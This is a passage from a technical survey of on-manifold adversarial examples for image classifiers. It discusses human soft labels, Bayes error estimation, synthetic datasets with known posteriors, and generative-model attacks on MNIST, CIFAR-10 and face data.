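
CIFAR-10H solves the problem of single labels only for existing images. Nobody has voted on the altered versions, and collecting those votes on a large scale would be expensive. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, they used up to 40,000 training images for 20 epochs and attacked half of each batch, which makes up to 400,000 altered images. At 51 votes each, 400,000 images would need 20.4 million judgements. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgements. At that rate, the labels for one network would cost about $153,000, and training would have to pause while people voted.

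### What people see in attacked photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues did collect labels for altered images, and they report how accurate their three human judges and GPT-4 were on the 2,629 that fooled the network:

| | Accuracy on the 2,629 images | Estimated accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0% | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | 44.12% | 85.31% |
| Average person | about 64% | 90.46% |

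The estimates for GPT-4 and for people assume that both would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. If people mislabelled 3% of those images, the estimate for people would fall to about 88%. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

The researchers had separately trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. Extrapolating from these, they found that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They take the match with the human estimate as a sign that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, so neither people nor networks could get them right. The match is suggestive at best, because the human estimate relies on a small panel and an assumption about the other images.

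The count of 727 invalid images depends on a lenient rule. An image stayed valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. An image originally labeled "horse" would stay valid if one person confidently called it a horse and the other three judges called it a dog. If votes estimate the posterior, the most probable label for that image is "dog". Under the posterior definition, more images could therefore be invalid than the researchers counted, although four votes are far too few to settle individual cases.

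### The best attainable error

Soft labels can also be used to estimate the Bayes error. With two classes, even the best classifier is wrong about an image as often as the less likely label occurs, so Ishida and colleagues average the probability of the less likely label over all images. Three images with soft labels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 contribute 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives an estimate of about 17%.

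They grouped CIFAR-10's ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals and artefacts, and applied this method to the votes in CIFAR-10H. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. Copied test images could not explain this, because the network also beat the estimate on a new test set.

The two sets of labels were collected differently, which explains the result. CIFAR-10's creators searched the web for class names, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H participants saw only the tiny pictures and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from people's votes, its error rate was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above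 it.

Ushio and colleagues rule out another explanation, the limited number of votes, by proving that too few votes make the estimate too low on average, not too high. To correct for the difference between the two kinds of label, they sort the images by people's soft labels and find the probabilities that best fit the dataset's labels without ever decreasing along that order. If 70% of people see an animal in a group of images but the dataset labels 99% of them as animals, the corrected probability is about 0.99. This correction gave far more reasonable estimates for CIFAR-10. It requires a recorded label for each image, and people must rank the images correctly, even if their confidence is off. Attacked images have no recorded labels, so nobody could check whether the same correction still holds for them.

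Nobody can compare these estimates with the true values on real data either. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends an existing workaround to other performance measures. The workaround is to add a known amount of label noise and check whether the estimate changes as it should. For instance, flipping 10% of the labels at random must raise a Bayes error of 1% to 10.8%.

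Results can depend heavily on the choice of estimator. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) measures how close a classifier has come to the best attainable performance on a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, where a score of 1 would mean that no improvement was possible. The same classifier scored from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

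### Human judgement or the dataset's posterior

*Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10H image that the dataset labels "deer". The people who saw it did not agree on any label and could not recover "deer". The original photograph may have shown a deer clearly, but the small image doesn't. Whether "deer" is the true label therefore depends on whether we use the label probabilities given the small image or those given the original photograph.

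Peterson and colleagues treat human judgement as the best available estimate of p(y|x). They argue that people are the only source from which researchers can sample labels for images, and so must be the standard. If that is right, training on people's votes instead of the dataset's labels should produce better classifiers, and it did. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images less similar to CIFAR-10. Other ways of softening the labels did not work as well. These modest gains show that votes contain useful information about the posterior, but not that the vote distribution equals it.

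A dataset's posterior also reflects how people built the dataset, which is an argument against treating it as the true label distribution. It depends on which search terms they used, how many images of each class they kept and which mistakes they failed to remove. If a search engine often returns pictures of moose for "deer" and nobody corrects them, "deer" can be the most probable label for a picture of a moose. A Bayes classifier for that dataset would then reproduce a label that a zoologist would call wrong.

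Tramèr and colleagues try to prove that labelling errors can make a dataset's Bayes classifier fragile even when people's judgement is robust. In their construction, one feature determines the oracle's label, many others are weakly related to that label, and a few recorded labels are wrong at random. As they define it, though, the errors don't depend on the weak features, so the Bayes classifier would ignore those features and the proof fails.

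The conclusion does hold if the mistakes follow the background. Suppose the recorded label matches the animal in 99% of pictures, and 10,000 faint background features each have a mean of 0.01 in the direction of the recorded label and a standard deviation of 1. When the recorded label matches the animal, the animal adds 4.6 to that label's log-odds and the background adds 2 on average. Shifting every background feature by 0.05 against the label subtracts 10. This changes the dataset's most probable label for about 95% of the correctly labelled pictures, although the animal is the same and no person would change their answer. A classifier that follows the dataset's posterior is then wrong by human judgement but correct under that posterior.

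Agreement among people also doesn't show that an image has a posterior, since all 51 members of a panel might read the speckled "5" as a "5". Anyone who uses people to check for on-manifold adversarial examples therefore has to ask them both what the image shows and whether it looks like real data.

For most unaltered images, it hardly matters whether the label distribution comes from people's votes or from the dataset. Nearly everyone agreed on the clean digits in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST study, and most CIFAR-10 images have little label uncertainty. The two distributions differ on ambiguous and mislabelled images, which are also the ones that classifiers most often get wrong. Votes are the right evidence for a claim that a classifier made a mistake a person would not make. But a claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors needs the dataset's posterior, because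 test error measures disagreement with recorded labels.

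## Datasets built so that the true labels are known

Researchers can invent a distribution and generate data from it, which gives them the true label distribution that they can't recover from a collection of photographs. The classifier still learns from a finite sample, as it would with real images, but whoever checks the attack knows the rule that produced the labels.

How much researchers know about the true labels depends on how they design the dataset. A program that draws letters determines which images can occur and which letter each one was meant to be, but p(y|x) may still be difficult to compute for a given image. A distribution with an explicit formula for each class also gives p(y|x).

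### Letters in a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues measured distances to the manifold on FONTS, a synthetic dataset of the letters "A" to "J" in 1,000 fonts from Google's public collection. They removed by hand any fonts that consisted of symbols or didn't render properly. A program then applied 112 random transformations to each of the 10,000 letter shapes, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels.

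Six numbers describe each transformation. Two shift the letter, two shear it, one scales it to between 75% and 115% of its size, and one rotates it by up to 90 degrees in either direction. The program draws each number uniformly from its range. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how the classifier's loss depends on the six numbers and adjust them instead of the pixels.

The program chooses the letter and the font before the transformation, and the attack changes neither. It can tilt or stretch an "A", but the program could still have produced the resulting image and labelled it "A", so no people or learned model have to confirm the label. Stutz and colleagues found misclassified letters this way, although these were much harder to find than regular adversarial examples.

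Under the posterior definition, "A" must also be the most probable letter. The hard cases are letters that look alike after a transformation. An "H" turned on its side looks like an "I" with wide serifs, and the program produces sideways letters as often as upright ones. In some of the odder fonts, a "C" may look much like a "G".

Strictly speaking, even these images nearly always have a definite label. Each letter shape varies in only six ways, so its images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and two such surfaces hardly ever meet. The sideways "H" from one font and the upright "I" from another may differ by only a few faint pixels, but under the exact posterior each still has its own label with certainty. The posterior is split between labels only if one letter is an exact transformed copy of another. A classifier that labels the sideways "H" as an "I" is therefore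 wrong under the definition, though most readers would make the same mistake.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a synthetic dataset usually called Adversarial Spheres. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the other half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the label is the sphere a point lies on. The support, the density and the posterior are all known exactly, and a perfect classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the centre.

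After each gradient step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true label however far it moves. Every misclassified point the attack finds is therefore an on-manifold adversarial example under the true posterior.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

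A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The network classifies every point correctly if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached such a solution. With a million training points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points, although well over half of its α values were outside that range.

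Suppose half of the α values are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the formula computes a weighted average of the α values. A random point puts about 50% of the weight on each half, which gives 0.8, and the classifier labels the point correctly. It makes a mistake only if more than 75% of the weight falls on the first half, which happens for roughly one random point in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can shift the weight from 50% to 75% by moving the point a distance of 0.26.

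Gilmer and colleagues prove that something like this must happen to any classifier with errors on the inner sphere. If its error rate there is μ, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The errors are furthest away on average when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, though, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere already begins 0.10 above it.

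| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error, in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.21 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 |

Making errors ten million times rarer makes them less than three times as distant. The researchers trained 60 networks with three architectures, and all 60 came close to this limit while their error rates were still high enough to measure.

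The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such a classifier or keep it error-free. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a different method to obtain a robust classifier. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. Features computed from these links separate the spheres robustly.

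### Faces and digits with a known posterior

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built datasets of recognisable images for which they could compute the posterior. People can judge whether a change to an image is visible, which they cannot do for a change of 0.18 to a point on a sphere.

They began with real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class. This model covers a curved manifold with many flat, low-dimensional patches and adds a little noise in every direction. They then sampled new images from the two models and used only these for training and testing. The new faces are somewhat blurred but realistic. They did this for 12 pairs of face classes and three pairs of digits.

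The fitted models are the true distribution of the sampled images. The two classes are equally common, so the posterior probability of class 1 is p₁(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x)), and a computer can evaluate both densities. Because the noise extends in every direction, every image, even a speckled one, has a positive density and therefore a defined posterior.

Richardson and Weiss prove that the Bayes classifier can be robust or fragile, depending on the shapes of the classes. Suppose all the patches are equally thin and equally spread out. As the noise becomes very small, the Bayes classifier chooses the class with the nearest patch. If patches of different classes are at least D apart, then for almost every image, a change shorter than D/2 can't alter the classifier's answer, because moving an image changes its distance from each patch by no more than the length of the move. This holds in any number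 of dimensions.

The result is different if one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. Let both classes be centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. Class 1 is then more probable only within about 0.03 of zero, so moving any of its points outwards by 0.04 makes class 2 more probable.

To create this asymmetry in images, the researchers added one very noisy component to each class. The average change needed to alter the Bayes classifier's answer fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for zeros and sixes. A change of 0.9 to a face is almost invisible.

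Richardson and Weiss count any changed prediction as a successful attack, although a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples under the posterior definition. A person would still see the same man after a change that makes "female" the more probable label. A designer who wants the posterior to agree with human judgement therefore has to choose the distribution accordingly.

The symmetric datasets come much closer to this, because changing the most probable label takes a visible change to the face. On these datasets, the researchers compared the Bayes classifier with a convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, and with two support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to separate the classes by the widest margin. A linear SVM can have only a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM can have a curved one based on how close an image is to the training examples. The table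 gives the average length of the changes that fooled each classifier.

| Classes | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 symmetric datasets, but it was easier to fool than the Bayes classifier on every one. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did training it on up to a million images. A change of 0.86 is far below what the Bayes classifier usually withstands, so most of the altered faces that fooled the network probably kept their most probable label under the true posterior, which makes them genuine mistakes.

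The RBF SVM learned a much more robust boundary from the same images, so the data contained enough information for one. But it was usually less accurate, reaching only 86% on the dataset of brown-haired faces. Nakkiran (2019) had already argued in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples are flaws in the classifier rather than properties of the data. The symmetric datasets are strong evidence for this, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust is known to exist for them.

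### A few latent numbers behind many features

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied how the Bayes classifier's robustness depends on the dimension of the data. In one of their models, the label y is +1 or −1, and the latent code z consists of k numbers, normally distributed around yμ with a standard deviation of 1. The input is

x = φ(Wz),

where the matrix W spreads the k numbers over d features, and φ is an increasing function applied to each feature. The posterior has an exact formula wherever data can occur.

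They define boundary risk as the probability that a classifier labels an input correctly but changes its answer somewhere within distance ε. If φ leaves its input unchanged and distance is Euclidean, their proof gives

boundary risk of the Bayes classifier ≤ ε / (√(2π) · σ),

where σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any code. In a simple case with features of comparable size, σ is √(d/k). With 784 features, 14 latent numbers and ε = 1, the boundary risk is at most 5%. With 784 latent numbers, the limit is 40%.

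The stretching protects the classifier because a small movement in z requires a large movement in x. The Bayes classifier in the proof first projects the input back onto the possible codes, which removes any part of the change that leaves the manifold. The remaining part, along the manifold, can move the code by at most 0.13 in the example with 14 latent numbers.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.3 is much stronger, because such a change can have a Euclidean length of 8.4. The limit then rises to 45%, which is too high to be useful. Javanmard and Mehrabi therefore require the stretching to grow faster than the greatest Euclidean length of the attacker's change for the risk to vanish.

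However, the posterior doesn't require this projection. Another Bayes classifier for the same data could omit it and have the adversarial examples that Petersen and Zech describe, which lie outside the support.

Low dimension also does not protect every classifier. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's example, a classifier that uses only the first feature has a boundary risk of at least 26% when ε = 1, however few latent numbers there are. But in their simulations, the boundary risk of a linear classifier trained against attacks, without using W or φ, fell towards zero as d/k grew.

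They also fitted mixture models to the zeros and sixes in MNIST, using patches of 1, 10 and 100 dimensions. On one sampled "6" from each model, the Bayes classifier first failed at distances of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. The distances shrink as the dimension grows, as the theory predicts, but they are probably too large because the attack was designed to fool a separately trained neural network and then tried on the Bayes classifier. Richardson and Weiss attacked their Bayes classifier directly, and a change of about 3 was enough to fool it on zeros and sixes, although their models also differed in other ways.

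### Curves that cross themselves

On FONTS and the spheres, an attack that stays within its class can never reach the true boundary between classes. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that this makes it impossible to tell whether a misclassified input was a difficult case. They also point out that real classes can touch, since a handwritten "1" and "7" are sometimes indistinguishable.

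Their own dataset, Squiggles, consists of drawings of curves, and the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they mainly analysed, a generator turns a code of 1,200 random numbers into a smooth curve, marks 100 points along it and draws them as a 60 by 60 pixel image. A geometry program computes the label from the 100 points. It can recompute the label after an attack has altered the code, so the researchers don't have to assume that the label stayed the same. However, they have no formula for the posterior over labels given an image, and two codes with different labels can produce almost identical drawings.

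They trained a standard network on 66 million drawings without repeating any, and then attacked it in two ways:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the latent code, at the most damaging size | 94.8% |
| On the pixels, with a Euclidean length of 0.15 | 12.86% |

The pixel changes are very hard to see. Confining the attack to the manifold lowers the error rate from 87% to about 5%.

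The two attacks measure size in different units, so the researchers tried nine sizes for the attack on codes and found that 0.075 was the most damaging. Larger changes were less damaging because they more often changed the true label and produced curves that were easier to classify. But a standard attack keeps pushing the network away from the original label even after the true label has changed, so a search that kept track of the true label might have found more errors.

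To estimate how difficult each drawing was, Kindermans and Staats looked for the smallest change to its code that altered the true label. About 6% of all drawings were within 0.01875 of the boundary, the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified without an attack. The on-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the boundary than typical drawings, but not as close as the errors made without an attack. The pixel attack succeeded almost everywhere, including on curves with obvious crossings.

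In another experiment, Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the pixels during training, so that slightly altered drawings became part of the data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again on difficult drawings. They call such errors excusable, but acknowledge that some misclassified drawings were still fairly far from the boundary, so the model still made some clear mistakes after training on 66 million images.

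### From invented data to photographs

Almost every point on the spheres had an on-manifold error close to it, while the drawings had few such errors. One likely reason is that an attacker can move in more directions on the spheres without leaving the data manifold.

| Dataset | What is known exactly | Dimensions of the data | Dimensions of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Which images can occur, and the intended letter | 6 for each letter shape | 784 |
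| Spheres | Support, labels and posterior | 499 | 500 |
| Mixture-model digits | Posterior for every image | 6 for each patch, plus noise | 784 |
| Latent model | Posterior on the support | k | d |
| Squiggles | The generator, and the label of every code | At most 200 | 3,600 |
| MNIST, for comparison | None of these | About 14, by one estimate | 784 |

Only one direction leads off a sphere at any point, so an attacker who has to stay on it can still move in almost every direction. Having to stay on the manifold of handwritten digits rules out nearly all directions. The spheres are therefore a poor guide to how common on-manifold errors are in images.

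The theorem about spheres doesn't carry over directly either, because a sphere extends equally in all directions, whereas MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A second hypothetical set contains only 0.01% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone didn't force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

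Invented data are better suited to testing general claims, because a single counterexample can disprove one. The spheres disprove the claim that adversarial examples always leave the manifold, and the symmetric faces disprove the claim that a network is fragile only when the best possible classifier is fragile too. A figure such as the 90% reduction on Squiggles, by contrast, comes from only one distribution, one network and one attack.

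Kindermans and Staats expect photographs to be harder than their drawings. Their training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and many ImageNet photographs could reasonably have more than one label. Higher resolution also made the drawings harder. When they doubled the width and height and allowed the same change per pixel, the accuracy of the network trained with noise fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. They think networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

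Richardson and Weiss also tested the classifiers on real images, using CelebA photographs and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. As with the synthetic images, the convolutional network and the linear SVM were easy to fool and the RBF SVM was harder to fool, although on CIFAR-10 the RBF SVM was about 7% less accurate than the network. The true posterior for the real images is unknown, so nobody can tell how robust the best possible classifier would be on them.

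Their mixture models can also estimate that missing posterior, since they were fitted to photographs. Networks trained only on the symmetric generated faces were about five percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real faces. The models therefore capture much of what distinguishes the classes, but the labels they give photographs are only estimates, unlike the exact labels of generated faces.

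## Approximating label-preserving changes with class-conditional generative models

Nobody can compute the posterior over labels for real handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model on a single class, adjusted its latent code until the classifier made a mistake, and treated every resulting image as a member of that class. Other researchers try to preserve the label by keeping perturbations small, using a list of harmless transformations, or using pairs of images known to show the same thing.

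### One VAE-GAN for each class

The model is a VAE-GAN, which joins the encoder and decoder of a VAE to the discriminator of a GAN. For EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues trained ten of them, one on the zeros, one on the ones and so on. The encoder turns an image x into a normal distribution q(z|x) over codes, with a mean and a variance for each of ten latent numbers. The decoder, dec, turns a code drawn from this distribution back into an image. The discriminator, dis, gives the probability that an image is real. Training minimises three losses:

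L_enc = E[ λ‖x − dec(z)‖₁ ] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

L_dec = E[ λ‖x − dec(z)‖₁ − log dis(dec(z)) ]

L_dis = −E[ log dis(x) ] − E[ log(1 − dis(dec(z))) ]

Each E is an average over the training images of one class and, where z appears, over codes drawn from q(z|x).

The encoder and decoder share the first term, which adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of x and those of the rebuilt image. Lowering it forces the code to carry enough information to rebuild the digit. With this term alone, though, the encoder could scatter the codes anywhere, and a code halfway between two others might decode to nonsense.

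The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence prevents this by penalising any departure of q(z|x) from a standard normal distribution p(z). For one latent number with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is 0 when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. Changing only the mean, to 2, raises it to 2, and changing only the variance, to 0.01, raises it to 1.8. Training therefore keeps the codes near zero and slightly imprecise, so the codes of different fives overlap. Neighbouring codes then tend to decode to similar digits, and an attack can move from one digit to another in small steps.

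The term −log dis(dec(z)) makes the images more realistic. It adds 0.7 to the decoder's loss if the discriminator gives the rebuilt digit a 50% probability of being real, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. A blurred digit can have a low pixel error but is easy to tell from a real one, so this term favours sharp strokes. The discriminator's loss falls when it gives real digits high probabilities and rebuilt digits low ones.

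The weight λ sets how much pixel accuracy counts relative to the other terms. Stutz and colleagues tuned it separately for some classes, using 2.5 for most EMNIST digits, 5.6 for ones and 2.25 for eights.

None of the three losses involves another class. The discriminator for fives compares real fives with rebuilt fives, so training never directly tests whether the decoder can produce a six.

### The attack on the latent code

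Once the models are ready, an attack on a test image x with label y has four steps:

1. Select the encoder and decoder for class y.
2. Encode the image as z = enc(x).
3. Search for a change ζ to the code that solves

   max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

   with all ten numbers in z + ζ staying between −2 and 2.
4. Return the decoded image x′ = dec(z + ζ) if the classifier gives it a label other than y.

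The search works like the pixel attack, but it adjusts ten latent numbers instead of 784 pixels. The decoder is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to each latent number. For example, raising one latent number by a unit might raise one pixel's value by 0.2 and lower another's by 0.1. If the loss has a slope of 3 with respect to the first pixel and −1 with respect to the second, its slope with respect to the latent number is 0.2 × 3 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.7.

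The limits of −2 and 2 keep the search away from unusual codes, on which the decoder had little training. About 95% of values from a standard normal distribution fall in this range, and all ten numbers fall inside it about 63% of the time.

The result, x′, is a newly decoded image rather than the original plus a perturbation. Even when ζ is zero, dec(enc(x)) differs slightly from x because the model doesn't reconstruct digits perfectly. The difference between x and x′ therefore includes reconstruction error as well as the change made by the attack. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could also attack the true generator, which reproduces each letter exactly and so adds no reconstruction error.

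Stutz and colleagues attacked 2,500 test images. One successful attack removed the tail of a handwritten "8", and another removed the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. When the attack used learned models of letters, it mostly changed the letters' boldness or small details. They published their code and trained models, so others can repeat the attack without training new VAE-GANs.

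### The assumption that replaces the posterior

The attack never evaluates the posterior inequality that defines an on-manifold adversarial example. It assumes instead that, for every code z′ in the search region,

p(y | dec(z′)) > p(k | dec(z′)) for every other label k,

where dec is the decoder for class y. In other words, whatever the class-y decoder produces counts as class y.

This approach makes two assumptions. The first is that the decoder's images lie on the class manifold of y, which training supports because every training image belonged to y. The second is that y is the most probable label everywhere on that manifold. This can fail where classes overlap, and a model trained only on fives can't be used to check whether an image is more likely to be a six. The VAE-GAN also doesn't calculate p(x′|5) and only produces images that resemble samples from that distribution.

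Using a class-conditional model still has a clear advantage over keeping the original label without any restriction. If the model of fives is good, an attack can move far in latent space and alter whole strokes, and there is still some reason to label the result a "5". With a single generator for all classes, Stutz and colleagues had to use a much smaller limit of 0.1 on latent perturbations.

### Why bound the code rather than the pixels

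This attack relies on the decoder to preserve the label and uses the latent bound only to keep the altered digit similar to the original. Stutz and colleagues call a norm on the manifold "significantly more meaningful" for this purpose than a norm on pixels.

Under a pixel bound, a grey speck in the background counts the same as a change at the end of a stroke if both alter a pixel by the same amount. A change to the code alters many pixels together, in a pattern the decoder learned from real digits, so limiting the change to the code limits how much the handwriting can change.

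The normal distribution also gives a scale for judging the budget. A change of 0.3 is roughly a third of a standard deviation of the variation within the class. The largest allowed change to a ten-number code has a Euclidean length of 0.95, while two random codes are typically about 4.5 apart. The altered "5" should therefore stay much closer to the original than to a randomly chosen five.

But this scale depends on the decoder. The same change to the code may slightly thicken the strokes of one digit and remove a loop from another, yet both count as the same size under the bound. A latent budget of 0.3 in one model also can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.3 in another.

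### Starting from a random code and asking people

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently. This is the error-region condition without an original test image to start from.

Their generator g(z, y) takes a code and a class. It is part of an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a classifier c to the usual discriminator. The classifier is trained to label both real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when c assigns its image to the intended class. Training therefore compares the classes with one another, unlike training separate VAE-GANs.

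To produce a "5" that the classifier f calls a "6", the attack draws a random code z⁰ and searches near it for a code z that minimises

−log f(6 | g(z, 5)) + λ₁ · (average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)) − λ₂ · log c(5 | g(z, 5)).

The first term falls as f assigns a higher probability to "6". The second is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its starting value. It keeps each search near its random starting point, so that repeated attacks don't all return the same image. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier assigns a higher probability to "5". Song and colleagues set its weight λ₂ to zero in every MNIST attack, so the search relied on the generator alone to preserve the digit.

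Five paid workers then chose a label for each image or marked it as not a legitimate example of any class, and the majority vote served as the true label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels.

For each of two networks with a certified guarantee against small pixel changes, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that fooled the network. They also attacked networks trained against pixel attacks, including the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

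| Network under attack | Images in which the majority saw the intended class |
|---|---|
| First certified network, MNIST | 86.6% |
| Second certified network, MNIST | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 85.2% |
| Network for house numbers (SVHN) | 84.2% |
| Network for male and female faces (CelebA) | 91.1% |

Every image in the certified-network experiments had already fooled the network, so the first two figures measure only how often people agreed with the generator. Without the votes, the researchers would have wrongly counted more than a tenth of those images as successes. Song and colleagues call all these figures success rates, but they are not the share of test images on which an attack fooled the network.

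Recognition rates also varied widely between digits, which the averages don't show. For the second certified network, people recognised 96.3% of the intended 8s but only 57.3% of the intended 1s. For the first, they recognised just 48.3% of the intended 1s. Class conditioning can therefore work well for most classes but fail about half the time for one.

A majority vote of three to two is weak evidence about the most probable label. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images, though the share varied by dataset.

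The votes also don't show that the images look like real data. In a separate test, Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People chose correctly 76.8% of the time for attacks on one certified network and 78.2% for attacks on the other, where guessing would give 50%. For pixel attacks with similar success rates, they chose correctly 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated digits looked more realistic than digits with large pixel changes, but people could still usually tell them from real ones.

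Results from other classifiers give the votes some indirect support. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training correctly labelled 95.1% of the human-confirmed images made to fool Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of these mistakes were therefore specific to the attacked network rather than caused by digits that were hard to read.

Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to think the classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the generator. For a random matrix with bounded, independent entries, they bound the average change in each output when every input may change by at most ε. The bound increases with the number of inputs and decreases with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so Song and colleagues expect the generator to be more stable.

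This argument is weak for digits because it limits the average change per pixel, and closing the gap in a "5" changes the average pixel by only 0.011. A high upper bound for the classifier also doesn't prove that its output changes much. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and the human votes are much better evidence.

### Conditional generators and leading eigenvectors

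Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) study attacks that start from a test image in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. Their first construction resembles Stutz and colleagues', but uses a single conditional model that takes the class as an input. The attack encodes the test image x with its label y, searches near the resulting code, and decodes with the same label. They used conditional VAEs for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

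| Dataset and training | Accuracy without an attack | Under a pixel attack | Under an attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, against pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, against pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |

Training against pixel attacks gave little protection against changes to the latent code. But the errors in the table were counted by assuming the original label was still correct, so the table doesn't show how many were real mistakes.

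Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets based on image quality, using 1 for MNIST but only 0.1 for CIFAR-10, where even small changes to the latent code blurred the generated images. Some of the fall to 3.41% may therefore come from blur, which moves a photograph away from the data manifold rather than along it. For ImageNet, they followed earlier work that used StyleGAN, a more powerful image generator, with a latent budget of 0.02. They don't describe any class conditioning for StyleGAN, so only the small latent budget protects the label in that experiment.

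Their second construction needs no neural generator. For each class, they compute the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how pixels vary together. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue measures how much the images vary along that pattern. The attack may add only a combination of the leading patterns:

x′ = x + Δz · A_y, with ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ε.

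The rows of A_y are the leading eigenvectors for class y. They have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the change to the image has the same Euclidean length as Δz. The attack can therefore stay within an ordinary limit on pixel changes while following directions in which the class varies.

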